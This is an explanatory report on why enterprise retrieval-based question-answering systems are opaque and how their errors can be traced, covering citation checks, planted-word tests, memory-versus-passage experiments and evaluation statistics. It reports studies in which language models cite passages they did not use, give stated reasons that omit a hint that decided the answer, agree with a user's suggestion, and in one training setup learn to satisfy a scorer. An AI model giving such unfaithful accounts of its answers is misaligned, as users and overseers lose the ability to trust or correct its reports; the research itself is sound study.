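# Opacity and error correction in enterprise question-answering systems

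## What is a learned question-answering system, and what makes it opaque?

A learned question-answering system is software that answers questions in ordinary language using a trained model and the documents, instructions and code around it. Companies and public bodies use these systems to inform staff and customers about policies, products, contracts and procedures. The model is usually a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece from patterns in its training data. Its weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output, are set during training and normally stay fixed during use, because further training on new material often damages a model's existing abilities (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). An employee who corrects the system in a chat therefore doesn't change its weights.

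Many enterprise systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first searches a document collection and then has the model write an answer from the passages found. The provider is the organisation that makes and supplies the model or system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. A system is opaque when the people who must rely on an output, or are accountable for it, cannot find out why the system produced it.

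### The path of a question

Suppose an employee of an insurance company types "How many weeks of parental leave do I get?" into the company's assistant. *AI-Assisted Knowledge Access for Legacy Enterprise Asset Management in Energy Operations* (Mercier, de Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system of this type at Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian electricity producer. The system answers engineers' questions about vendor manuals, database fields and in-house procedures.

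The system must first apply a rule to decide which documents the employee may see, and anyone who can read the rule can explain why it let a document through. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for a control layer in enterprise AI, lists identity, role, data classification, geography and contractual permissions among the conditions to check, because a search for similar text can return a document that the employee could not open directly. The proposal also calls for a record of each decision, with the document version and a reason code.

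Next, a trained model usually rewrites the question to suit the search. *MM-BizRAG* (2026) prints the instructions for one such model, which include expanding abbreviations if the background material defines them and not adding a date that the question lacks. The model has to interpret these instructions and may not follow them. The Ontario team limits the rewriting to using standard terminology, spelling out acronyms and preserving exact identifiers.

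The Ontario system's search uses both rules and a trained model. Before the search, software cuts the documents into passages, and an embedding model, which is also a trained model, turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system then matches words using rules and also compares these lists. The comparison is fixed arithmetic, but the numbers come from the embedding model and were not written by hand.

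The search returns more passages than the model should read, so the system ranks them. In *MM-BizRAG*, a language model does the ranking and is instructed to judge how useful each passage is for the question. A rule then determines which passages to keep. The Ontario code calculates how much space the standing instructions take, reserves room for the answer, fills the remaining space from the top of the ranking and drops the rest. A passage with the right number of weeks can therefore be dropped because a model ranked it ninth and only eight fit.

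Ordinary code now assembles the prompt, the full text that goes to the language model: the deployer's instructions, the surviving passages, perhaps the earlier conversation, and the question. From there the trained model takes over. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the mechanics. The model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score as a candidate for the next position. A formula converts the scores into probabilities:

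pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is a setting called temperature. The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the highest-scoring tokens. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ continuations of 20 tokens, so nobody could have written out or approved the answers in advance.

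The model usually generates the citations under the answer as well. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on AI systems in use, points out that nothing independently checks these citations, and a citation can name a passage the model did not use in its answer. At Ontario Power Generation, ordinary code turns a cited title into a working link. Some designs use a second trained model to check the first one's answer. Weeger, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engineering Blueprint for On-Premises Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, use extra calls to a language model both for this check and to filter improper requests. Their design's evaluation with industry partners is still pending.

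The last component, the log, follows fixed rules. According to *Beyond Training*, RAG platforms can record which documents the search found, what text went to the model and which citations came out. The Ontario system also records search scores, token counts and the time each stage took. From such a log, the insurer can reconstruct exactly what the model received when the employee asked about her leave, but not how the model turned those passages into an answer.

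### When a wrong answer led back to a rule

Older systems had no such gap. In a rule-based expert system, people write the knowledge as if-then statements, and a separate program, the inference engine, applies them. The best-known example is MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that identified likely causes of an infection and recommended antibiotics. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, shows how to correct MYCIN with the help of a companion program called TEIRESIAS.

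In his example, MYCIN names the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as a probable cause, and a physician disagrees. TEIRESIAS displays the rule responsible, RULE184: if the category of the organism is unknown, and the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, there is weak evidence (0.3 on MYCIN's scale) for *Pseudomonas*. The physician accepts the rule but objects that the category should have been known. TEIRESIAS then lists the two rules that could have determined the category and marks the condition that failed in each. The physician finds both rules correct, concludes that one is missing and types in a new rule, RULE383. TEIRESIAS prints its interpretation of his English, which is wrong at first, and he corrects that too.

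Davis had planted the fault by deleting an existing rule, so the episode demonstrates a method but gives little evidence of how often it worked. It also depended on Davis's stated assumption that the expert can understand the system's behaviour in terms of its rules.

Even where that held, large sets of rules were hard to maintain. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes a rule-based program that Digital Equipment Corporation used regularly to configure its VAX computers. After seven years the program, by then called XCON, had 6,200 rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that about half of them changed every year and that changing them was getting harder. Language models later made it possible to avoid writing rules, since they take questions in any wording and answer from ordinary documents. But a company's own material is mostly absent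 from public training data. RAG, which Weeger and colleagues trace to a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and others, supplies that material when a question is asked. In the Ontario pilot, the median time for a task fell from 14.2 to 8.3 minutes, although only nine people took part. Such software can read a staff handbook as it stands, but there is no longer a numbered rule behind each answer.

### Three sources of opacity

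People call a system a black box for different reasons, which require different remedies. Burrell (2016) distinguishes three of these reasons in *How the machine thinks*. Her examples included spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring, but the distinction also applies well to question answering.

One source of opacity is secrecy, when a company or state keeps a system's workings to itself. Disclosure, whether voluntary or required by contract or law, would remove it. Another source is lack of expertise. The personnel officer at the insurer cannot read the code that enforces the access rule, but a programmer at the same company can. Training or hiring solves this problem.

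The remaining source of opacity is machine learning itself and the scale at which it works. It affects even an expert with full access to the system. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of DeepSeek-V3, an openly published model, as 600 billion parameters, or weights. Looking at one weight per second would take about 19,000 years. The larger difficulty is that a weight has no meaning of its own comparable to "the category of the organism is unknown". The same weight contributes to answers about parental leave, tax law and football. Researchers can examine parts of such a computation, but no person can follow it from question to answer as the physician followed RULE184.

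A provider's closed model is opaque because it is secret as well as large. The insurer sends a prompt and gets text back, but it cannot inspect the weights, so neither it nor any expert it hires can use even the partial methods that exist. It also knows little about how the model was run. Hydari and Iqbal list model version, routing between machines, numerical precision and the mix of requests on a server among the things that can vary inside a hosted service, mostly beyond the customer's control. Providers sometimes withhold simpler controls too. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature.

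The insurer could instead run an openly published model on its own machines. Weeger and colleagues wrote their design for this arrangement. The insurer would then hold the weights and decide when to replace them, though the model would be just as large. In either case, the documents, search, instructions and log can remain open to inspection, so much more of the system can be examined than the phrase "black box" suggests.

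### Fluent falsehoods and changing answers

Opacity matters more because a wrong answer often looks right. Language models rarely misspell a word, yet they get specific facts wrong in fluent sentences. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* attributes this difference to the data, since spelling follows patterns that recur in millions of texts and a person's birthday follows none. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

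Their mathematical argument compares writing with a simpler task, that of sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones. Any language model can serve as a sorter, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. On a test set made up half of valid statements and half of errors, the two tasks are linked:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − (number of valid statements / number of erroneous ones) − δ

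The term δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and is small after the first stage of training. The middle term is also small for birthdays, because each correct date has 364 wrong alternatives. So when nothing in the data helps distinguish true statements from false ones, the model must also write false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. The bound would not apply to a model that always replied "I don't know", but later training discourages that answer. Most tests of language models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who tune their models to such tests end up rewarding guesses.

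The length of parental leave at one insurer is an arbitrary fact, like a person's birthday, so a model can't infer from general patterns in English whether the number is 12 or 16. Retrieval helps by putting the number into the prompt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, count retrieval among the effective remedies, but note that hallucination persists in the most advanced models. Retrieval can also introduce errors, because a model may accurately reproduce a passage that is out of date. Mercier and colleagues found outdated procedures among the causes of failure in their pilot.

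Consumer chatbots show the same weakness. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked five of them 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the answers were generally right, but several chatbots gave the weekly allowance for asylum seekers as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Full Fact's head, Chris Morris, thought the real problem was that the chatbots sounded equally confident whether or not the figure was current.

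Some of the chatbots also changed their answers from day to day. Asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several gave the correct answer, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. One cause is that the software is designed to pick each next token at random, according to the tokens' probabilities. If "12" has a probability of 0.6 and "16" has 0.4, about four in ten employees will see the correct number, 16. If someone then complains about a wrong answer, whoever retests the question once may get the right answer and find no problem.

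Another cause is shared computing. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly change the arithmetic, as can a different chip. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test in which researchers sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks, and the probabilities it returned kept changing. The effect is usually harmless. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds it negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model's choice was already uncertain.

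The prompt may also differ even when the question is the same, because someone has added a document or the conversation has gone differently. Hydari and Iqbal stress that a run is repeatable in principle if the model, the prompt, the random draws and the numerical environment all stay the same. A deployer can save and replay the prompt, but can seldom hold the other three constant on a hosted service.

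### Twelve weeks instead of sixteen

The fictitious insurer has raised its parental leave from 12 weeks to 16. Its assistant, a RAG system built on a provider's closed model, keeps telling staff 12, even after an employee reports the mistake. This is a recurring error, a mistake that returns whenever someone asks the same or an equivalent question, even after it has been reported. With a system like MYCIN, the insurer would look for the rule that contains the 12 and change it to 16. In the RAG system, the old number might have come in at almost any point between the document collection and the model's weights, and the answer would read the same in each case.

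The personnel department has to decide what could justify letting staff rely on the assistant when nobody can check an answer by retracing how it was produced. Somebody has to correct the answer "12 weeks" so that it stays corrected however the question is worded, without making correct answers wrong. Someone also has to take responsibility for what happened to the employee who arranged her return to work after 12 weeks, although by the time she complains, the assistant's model, documents and instructions may differ from those the insurer approved.

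## Do citations and stated reasons show how an answer was produced?

The insurer's assistant puts a link under its answer about parental leave. An employee who follows the link and finds the same number on a handbook page knows that a company document contains the number, but not whether the model took it from that page. If the model got the number elsewhere, correcting the page may not correct the answer.

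### Support without use

A claim is grounded when the source cited for it supports it. A citation is faithful when it also reflects what produced the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The search finds a passage saying that Berlin is the capital, and the model answers "Berlin" and cites it. The model may have taken the answer from the passage, or it may have already learned the answer in training and then picked a passage that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The reader can't tell which happened, because the answer and the link are the same in both cases.

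On their definition, a citation is faithful if the search returned the document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Most citation checks test for support but not for the causal effect. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the causal effect as a critical assumption that remains unverified.

The difference matters once a fact changes. Suppose the insurer's handbook also gives the legal minimum for parental leave, a number that appeared many times in the model's training data. The model produces the number from its weights and cites the handbook page, which gives the same number. If parliament then raises the minimum and the personnel department updates the page, the model may keep giving the old number while linking to a page that contradicts it.

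### Bloomberg's check on quotations

It is easier to check whether a cited document supports an answer than whether the system used that document to produce it. Kabra, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe in *EvidenT* how they checked for support at Bloomberg, the financial data company. In a one-month pilot, 55 employees in operations, legal, support and other roles asked a standard RAG system about 4,000 questions. The model was instructed to answer only from the retrieved documents and to list their addresses.

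The citations failed in three recurring ways. Some links led to pages the search had never returned, because the model had made up a plausible address. Others led to a real document that didn't contain the cited claim, which Kabra and colleagues call citation drift. Even when the document was correct, the relevant sentence could be hard to find in a long page.

EvidenT, the system they built in response, collects quotations before it writes anything:

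1. The system searches several document collections at once. A language model then copies out, word for word, the passages that bear on the question, each with the address of its document.
2. Ordinary code breaks each passage into overlapping sequences of five words, known as 5-grams, and calculates what share of them also occur in the document at that address.
3. If the share is above 0.7, the code keeps the passage. If it is lower but not zero, the code cuts the passage down to the part that matches. If it is zero, the code looks for a match in the other retrieved documents and corrects the address, or drops the passage if it finds none.
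4. A second call to the language model writes the answer from the remaining passages, with a citation after each sentence. The interface highlights the quoted words in the original document.

The calculation in the second step is

overlap(p, d) = |G₅(p) ∩ G₅(d)| / |G₅(p)|

where p is the passage, d is the document and G₅ is the collection of five-word sequences in each. Suppose the handbook reads "Employees may take sixteen weeks of paid parental leave" and the model copies it with "twelve". The sentence has five such sequences, and four of them include the number. The overlap is 0.2, so the code keeps only "weeks of paid parental leave" and the wrong number disappears. In a 30-word passage, however, a wrong number in the middle spoils only 5 of 26 sequences. The overlap is then 0.81, and the code keeps the whole passage with the mistake in it. Kabra and colleagues rely on language models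 being nearly perfect at copying text, which would make such slips rare.

They tested the system on about 500 questions from the pilot, using two openly published models from Meta, Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion weights) and Llama-3.3-70B (70 billion). For comparison, they gave the same models two prompts, one asking for citations and one asking for a citation after every sentence.

| Method | Cites a document chosen by experts, 8B | The same, 70B | Links to a page the search did not return, 8B | The same, 70B |
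|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for citations | 52% | 73% | 31% | 18% |
| Prompt asking for one after every sentence | 47% | 71% | 54% | 23% |
| EvidenT | 77% | 93% | 0% | 0% |

Demanding more citations mostly produced more invented ones, especially from the smaller model. The paper's main result, an average gain of 29%, matches the larger model's relative improvement. The smaller model improved by 48% over the first prompt and 64% over the second.

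The zeros in the last row follow from the design. The code forwards only passages it has found in a retrieved document, so an invented page is very unlikely to be cited. The second model could still have miscopied an address, but it never did in the test. The figures for documents chosen by experts are more informative, but an answer passes if just one of its citations is on the experts' list, so it can pass with an unsupported sentence in it.

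In the intermediate results, the smaller model attached the wrong address to 24% of the passages it copied, and the larger model did so for 13.5%. The code corrected this drift by matching the text. The process took about 12 seconds per question, compared with 10 for the ordinary system.

Bloomberg then ran EvidenT for five months with more than 200 employees. The rate of helpful ratings was 28% higher, in relative terms, than with the earlier system, relevance ratings rose by 19%, and 90% of users kept using EvidenT. Kabra and colleagues warn against attributing these figures to the citation check, because search quality, the interface, the mix of users and their working habits also influence them. A controlled comparison has not yet been done, and whether readers open the highlighted sources is a separate question.

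EvidenT establishes that the words of an answer occur in the source. In its answers, 98–99% of ten-word sequences did, against about 30% with the two prompts. But overlap can't show that the source determined the answer. A model whose weights already favour an answer can copy the passages that agree with it and leave out the others. The check also doesn't help with an outdated handbook, since "12 weeks", copied exactly from last year's edition, gets a perfect score. Kabra and colleagues designed the system for answers that stay close to the original wording, so it isn't meant for questions whose answer has to combine several rules.

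### Moving a citation with four words

Post-rationalisation can't be detected from a finished answer alone, so researchers look for it by changing the prompt and running the model again. Wallat and colleagues reasoned that if the answer stays the same, adding irrelevant text to the documents shouldn't change a faithful citation. They tested Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer with citations, on questions answerable from Wikipedia. After each answer, they appended a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", to another document and asked the question again.

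The model cited the altered document for that phrase in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These percentages cover only the answers in which the phrase appeared again, about two thirds of the total.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control that the original lacked. They ran the same prompt without the planted words and subtracted:

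attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | nothing planted)

The control matters most for passages that the model already cites for another sentence. Counting a citation anywhere in the answer, the model cites these passages 100% of the time without planting, because Khan and Bhuyan selected them for being cited, and 79–90% of the time after planting. The planted words therefore reduced the number of citations, if anything, although the 79–90% figure alone would suggest widespread post-rationalisation.

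Their main measure avoids this problem. It tests passages that the search returned but the model did not use, and it counts a citation only if it is attached to the answer sentence from which the planted words were copied. The control rate is zero because removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and the model repeats its original answer when random token choice is switched off. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

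With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly published model with about 7 billion weights, the citation moved to the altered passage in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia. Khan and Bhuyan summarise this as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven, which fits two of the three sets. The rate was 2.9% on a fourth set, based on other web pages. The rate depends on the documents, so an insurer can't assume that either one in seven or 2.9% applies to its own handbook.

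Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading. Their prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and after the planting, the words were in the passage about the television episode. A model that cites that passage could be following the instruction literally. Even then, the citation shows where some of the words occur but not which passage supplied the answer.

Khan and Bhuyan found no sign that training models to find correct answers makes them cite better. They tested three search agents, models trained to run their own searches, which all started from the same Qwen model. The agents' developers had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and the reward depended mainly on whether the final answer matched a reference. Two agents, Search-R1 and ReSearch, post-rationalised about as often as the original model. The third, R-Search, did so slightly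 more often on all four sets, but the difference was statistically significant on only one, where it was 3 percentage points.

The experiment would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. It also gave the agents fixed passages, and they might cite differently when they search for themselves. Still, the result makes sense, because an agent lost no reward for attaching the wrong citation to a right answer.

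### Changing the fact in the passage

Planted words can show that a citation is unreliable, but not where the answer came from. To find out, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, take a value that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, usually a date, replace it throughout the passages with a false one and ask again. If the model now gives the false value, it used the passages. If it still gives the original value, which no longer appears anywhere in the prompt, it must have drawn on its weights.

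Across six openly published models, 1.2% to 15.7% of testable claims came from memory. In the Qwen family, the rate mostly rose with size, from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the one with 14 billion weights, perhaps because larger models remember more. The 14-billion model also relied on memory more often when the false date was further from the true one, in 8.5% of cases when the dates were 2 to 5 years apart and 17.6% when they were more than a century apart.

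The four larger models gave citations for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about the same share as for claims they took from the passages. The presence of a citation is therefore almost no evidence that the model used the cited passage.

Abbas and colleagues then tried the usual automatic check, a second model trained to detect whether one text implies another. It did no better than chance at distinguishing claims made from memory from claims based on the passages. They attribute this to the nature of the problem, since a model answering from memory picks a source that agrees with it. This explanation holds for ordinary use, where the passage and the memory agree and no check of support could separate the two kinds of claim. In their experiment, however, the cited passage never contained the date that the model gave from memory, so a good checker should have detected the contradiction.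 With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the checker instead rated the claims from memory as better supported than the others. The result therefore also suggests that such checkers are poor at spotting a changed number, which is the mistake in the insurer's answer.

Abbas and colleagues compared ten detection methods. The best one measured how the model's probability for the disputed token changed when the passages were removed. If "1982" is still likely without the passages, it was probably already in the model's memory. Given one claim from memory and one from the passages, this method identifies which is which about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They consider this too inaccurate to act on, partly because the method measures what is in the model's memory rather than which source the model used.

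In about a quarter of all cases, the largest Qwen model gave a more helpful answer that included the date from the passages, the date from its training and a warning that the source seemed wrong. Such a warning could help a company catch an error in a document early.

All of these experiments used public facts, and memory should interfere less with a company's private figures. The risk is greater where internal documents repeat public information, such as legal minimums, tax rates or the specifications of well-known products.

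### Paying for better citations

If rewards for correct answers don't improve citations, developers can reward the citations and the reasoning directly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, trained models to write a plan, a list of the documents they would use, their reasoning and then the answer. They rewarded the models for using the right format, choosing the right documents and giving the right answer. A second language model also judged whether the reasoning followed the plan, used only the listed documents, was supported by them and led to the answer.

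On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the share of a 7-billion-parameter model's outputs that passed the judge rose from 58% to 84%. The share of exactly correct answers also rose, from 36% to 53%, so greater faithfulness in this sense didn't reduce accuracy. But the pass rate reached 82% even without the judge's reward, so most of its increase came from the simpler rewards, which include one for listing the correct documents.

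*Beyond Correctness* (2025) applies a similar idea to search agents. One of its measures is how often an agent's reasoning after a search uses what the search returned. For Search-R1, which was rewarded only for its answers, a judge model put this rate at 56% on HotpotQA, another set of questions that combine several documents. Adding a reward for using the search results raised the average rate across seven question sets from 61% to 70%, and slightly more answers were correct. When the researchers introduced this reward at the start of training instead of later, the rate rose to 77%, but accuracy was lower than with the later start. They interpret this as the agent learning to satisfy the scorer.

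Both methods rely on a model to judge what good reasoning looks like. Liu and colleagues found 93% agreement between their judge and two human annotators on 500 outputs, but the questions were public. At Bloomberg, a language model's ratings of whether passages were relevant correlated only weakly with those of the company's experts (r = 0.3). A judge that works on Wikipedia may therefore do badly on specialised internal documents.

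Liu and colleagues state that their measure covers whether the written reasoning is consistent and supported by the documents. They do not claim to recover the model's actual computation. In this report's terms, both methods make outputs better grounded and more coherent, but do not establish whether they are faithful. Khan and Bhuyan propose a reward closer to faithfulness, which would penalise the model during training when its citation follows planted words, but they have not yet tried it.

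### Reasons in the model's own words

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a deployer can ask any model to explain its answer. The result can resemble MYCIN's display of RULE184, but MYCIN had applied that rule, whereas a language model generates its explanation the same way it generates the rest of its output.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether a model's stated reasoning shows what influenced its answer. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and an honest account of its reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1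 in 39%. In the other cases, the models usually argued for the hinted answer as if they had reached it by working through the question.

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment on eleven more recent models and looked at the final answer, the part users normally see. They added a user's suggestion to each question and told the model to end with a line naming the information it had relied on. To test whether the suggestion had mattered, they removed it and asked the question four more times. When the model had followed the suggestion, they counted it as influential if the model gave the same answer at most once without it, and as making no difference if the model gave that answer at least three times without it.

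Nine of the eleven models named the suggestion in only 1–31% of the cases in which it had been decisive. The other two named it more often, but also when it had played no role. GPT-5 mini named it in 71% of the decisive cases and 65% of the others, so its statement carried hardly any information about whether the suggestion had influenced the answer. GPT-5.5 did better, with 55% and 23%. At the insurer, an employee might ask, "It's 12 weeks of leave, isn't it?" If the assistant agrees because she suggested it, she may mistake the reply for independent confirmation.

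Reading the model's reasoning as well as its answer might help a little. Zhou and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which models acknowledged misleading hints more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. They found the same gap in their own training experiment. They scored each model by balanced accuracy, which averages how often it named a source that mattered and how often it refrained from naming one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.50. A model they had trained to acknowledge influences in its reasoning scored 0.74 there but only 0.50 in the answer.

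They had more success training the final statement directly. Their method, CREDIT, takes a model's own answers, removes each piece of supplied information to test whether it mattered, and rewrites only the last line to match the result. For Qwen3-8B, balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86. The training covered users' suggestions, retrieved passages, software tool output and answers from other AI systems. Training on users' suggestions alone made the statements about the other kinds of information less accurate.

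CREDIT comes closer to faithfulness than the judges' rewards because its labels record what changed the answer. But the trained model was still wrong in about one in six cases, mostly because it failed to distinguish agreeing with a piece of information from depending on it. The labels also describe only the effect of removing something, so a passage that reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway counts as having no influence, whatever happened inside the model.

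### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to find out how a model produced an answer by studying the numbers it computed along the way. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) offers an account of one type of wrong answer. The researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to a recognisable concept. They found a group of features that are active by default and lead the model to decline a question. When a prompt contains a familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress the refusal, and the model answers. When the prompt contains an invented name, Michael Batkin, the model still declines.

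When the researchers artificially activated the features for known entities, the model confidently named a sport for Batkin. They suggest that some natural errors arise in the same way, when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model lacks the requested fact. For example, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he hadn't written. This adds a mechanism to the statistical argument of Kalai and colleagues, which explains why models produce false facts but not what happens in a particular answer.

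According to Abbas and colleagues, van Dort and Heuss (2026) found that a model with 8 billion weights produced its citations by shallow rules of thumb, in a process that ran alongside the one producing the answer. If this holds for other models, it would explain why four planted words can change a citation without changing the answer.

These methods are still far from ready for routine diagnosis. The Anthropic researchers reported that their approach gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that each explanation covered only part of the computation. In the insurer's case, these methods might show that the model relied more on its memory than on a passage, but they wouldn't identify an outdated page in the document collection.

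The insurer can't use these methods on its own while it relies on a provider's closed model. Finding features requires the model's internal activity for each token, and testing an explanation requires changing that activity and observing the effect. Only the provider can do this or grant access. The insurer could study an openly published model instead, but its findings might not apply to the model that gave the wrong answer.

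The insurer can still change what goes into the closed model. If the log contains the full prompt, the insurer can replace "12" with "13" wherever the passages give the length of the leave, then run the prompt several times. If the assistant switches to 13, it is taking the number from the passages, and the department should look for an outdated document. If it keeps answering 12, the number is coming from somewhere else, such as the model's weights, the standing instructions or an earlier turn in the conversation.

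## What evidence can justify relying on answers nobody can trace?

Replacing one number in a saved prompt can help the insurer trace a wrong answer it already knows about. Before the personnel department opens the assistant to all staff, it also needs good reason to rely on thousands of answers that nobody there will check. Researchers disagree about whether tests alone can justify this reliance or whether people must also be able to understand how the model works.

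### Readable models or reliable ones

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions need interpretable models. Developers restrict such a model to a form people can follow, such as a short list of if-then rules learned from data. She calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated to understand, and a provider's closed language model is both.

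Rudin doesn't accept a separate explanation as a substitute. If an explanation matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. American courts use a secret model called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Rudin reports that three readable rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predict this equally well. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, so if staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of the forms will contain an error. Rudin also helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid. The accuracy of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1%, but readable models exposed faults in the data, and correcting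 those faults improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, verifying a result's accuracy can matter more than explaining it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of its mechanism. They rely on evidence that the drugs work. London would limit each system to the specific tasks it has been tested on.

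Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, develop a theory they call computational reliabilism, which holds that a person is justified in believing an output if the process behind it gives correct results most of the time. Evidence of that reliability can come from formal testing, checks that small changes in the input don't greatly change the result, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They add that being justified in believing an output doesn't settle whether a doctor should act on it.

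These arguments come mainly from medicine and criminal justice, but the insurer can apply them to its own questions. If an employee asks which form to use for a train fare and gets a wrong answer, the finance department returns the form and she loses a few minutes. Rudin's argument doesn't cover this case. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a tutorial she co-wrote, notes that machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, whereas in a high-stakes decision even one error may be too many. London would presumably ask for a modest test on questions about forms, and neither position requires anyone to read the model's weights.

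Suppose a customer asks whether her travel policy covers a heart condition she had before she bought it. A mistaken "yes" could leave her with a hospital bill of tens of thousands. Rudin's position would require a readable model, but Rudin bases her claim about accuracy on tables, which are very different from a free-text question and a long policy document. No short list of rules can interpret every question a customer might type.

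The insurer could still put the decision itself into rules. A language model would identify the topic and prompt the user for missing details, and ordinary code would then check the policy version, whether the customer declared the condition and whether she paid the extra premium. This works because the insurer wrote the conditions. Rules won't help with a question that nobody foresaw. Rudin concedes that some uses may require a black box, although she had not come across such a use.

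Under London's position, the assistant could answer the customer directly, provided the insurer had tested it on questions about earlier illnesses. A good score on general travel insurance questions would not be enough. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because pharmacies sell the same tablet that was tested in the trial, while a provider can change a model after the test.

Enterprise answers are easier to check than medical predictions, because the insurer can look up what its policy covers but a doctor can't look up whether a tumour will return. If the assistant quotes a clause, and someone confirms that the clause is genuine, applies to this customer and answers her question, the clause is their reason for believing the answer, and how the model found it matters much less. The insurer has to rely on tests for all the answers that nobody checks this way.

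### What 300 correct answers can show

Suppose the department draws 300 questions at random from those that staff really ask, and the assistant answers all of them correctly. The error rate in the test is zero, but the rate in use may be higher. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

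(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system makes no errors on 300 test questions, the upper bound on its error rate is about 1%. A system with a higher error rate would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of getting every question right. If the assistant receives 50,000 questions a year, a 1% error rate still means 500 wrong answers.

| Questions, all answered correctly | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Wrong answers this allows in 50,000 |
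|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | about 4,750 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 50 |

A few errors raise the bound quickly. With three wrong answers in 300, the measured rate is 1% but the upper bound is about 2.6%, or nearly 1,300 wrong answers a year.

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. A test writer can turn 30 questions into 300 by wording each one in ten ways. If the ten versions always succeed or fail together, the test contains only 30 independent observations, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. Varied wordings are still worth testing, but they don't count as additional topics.

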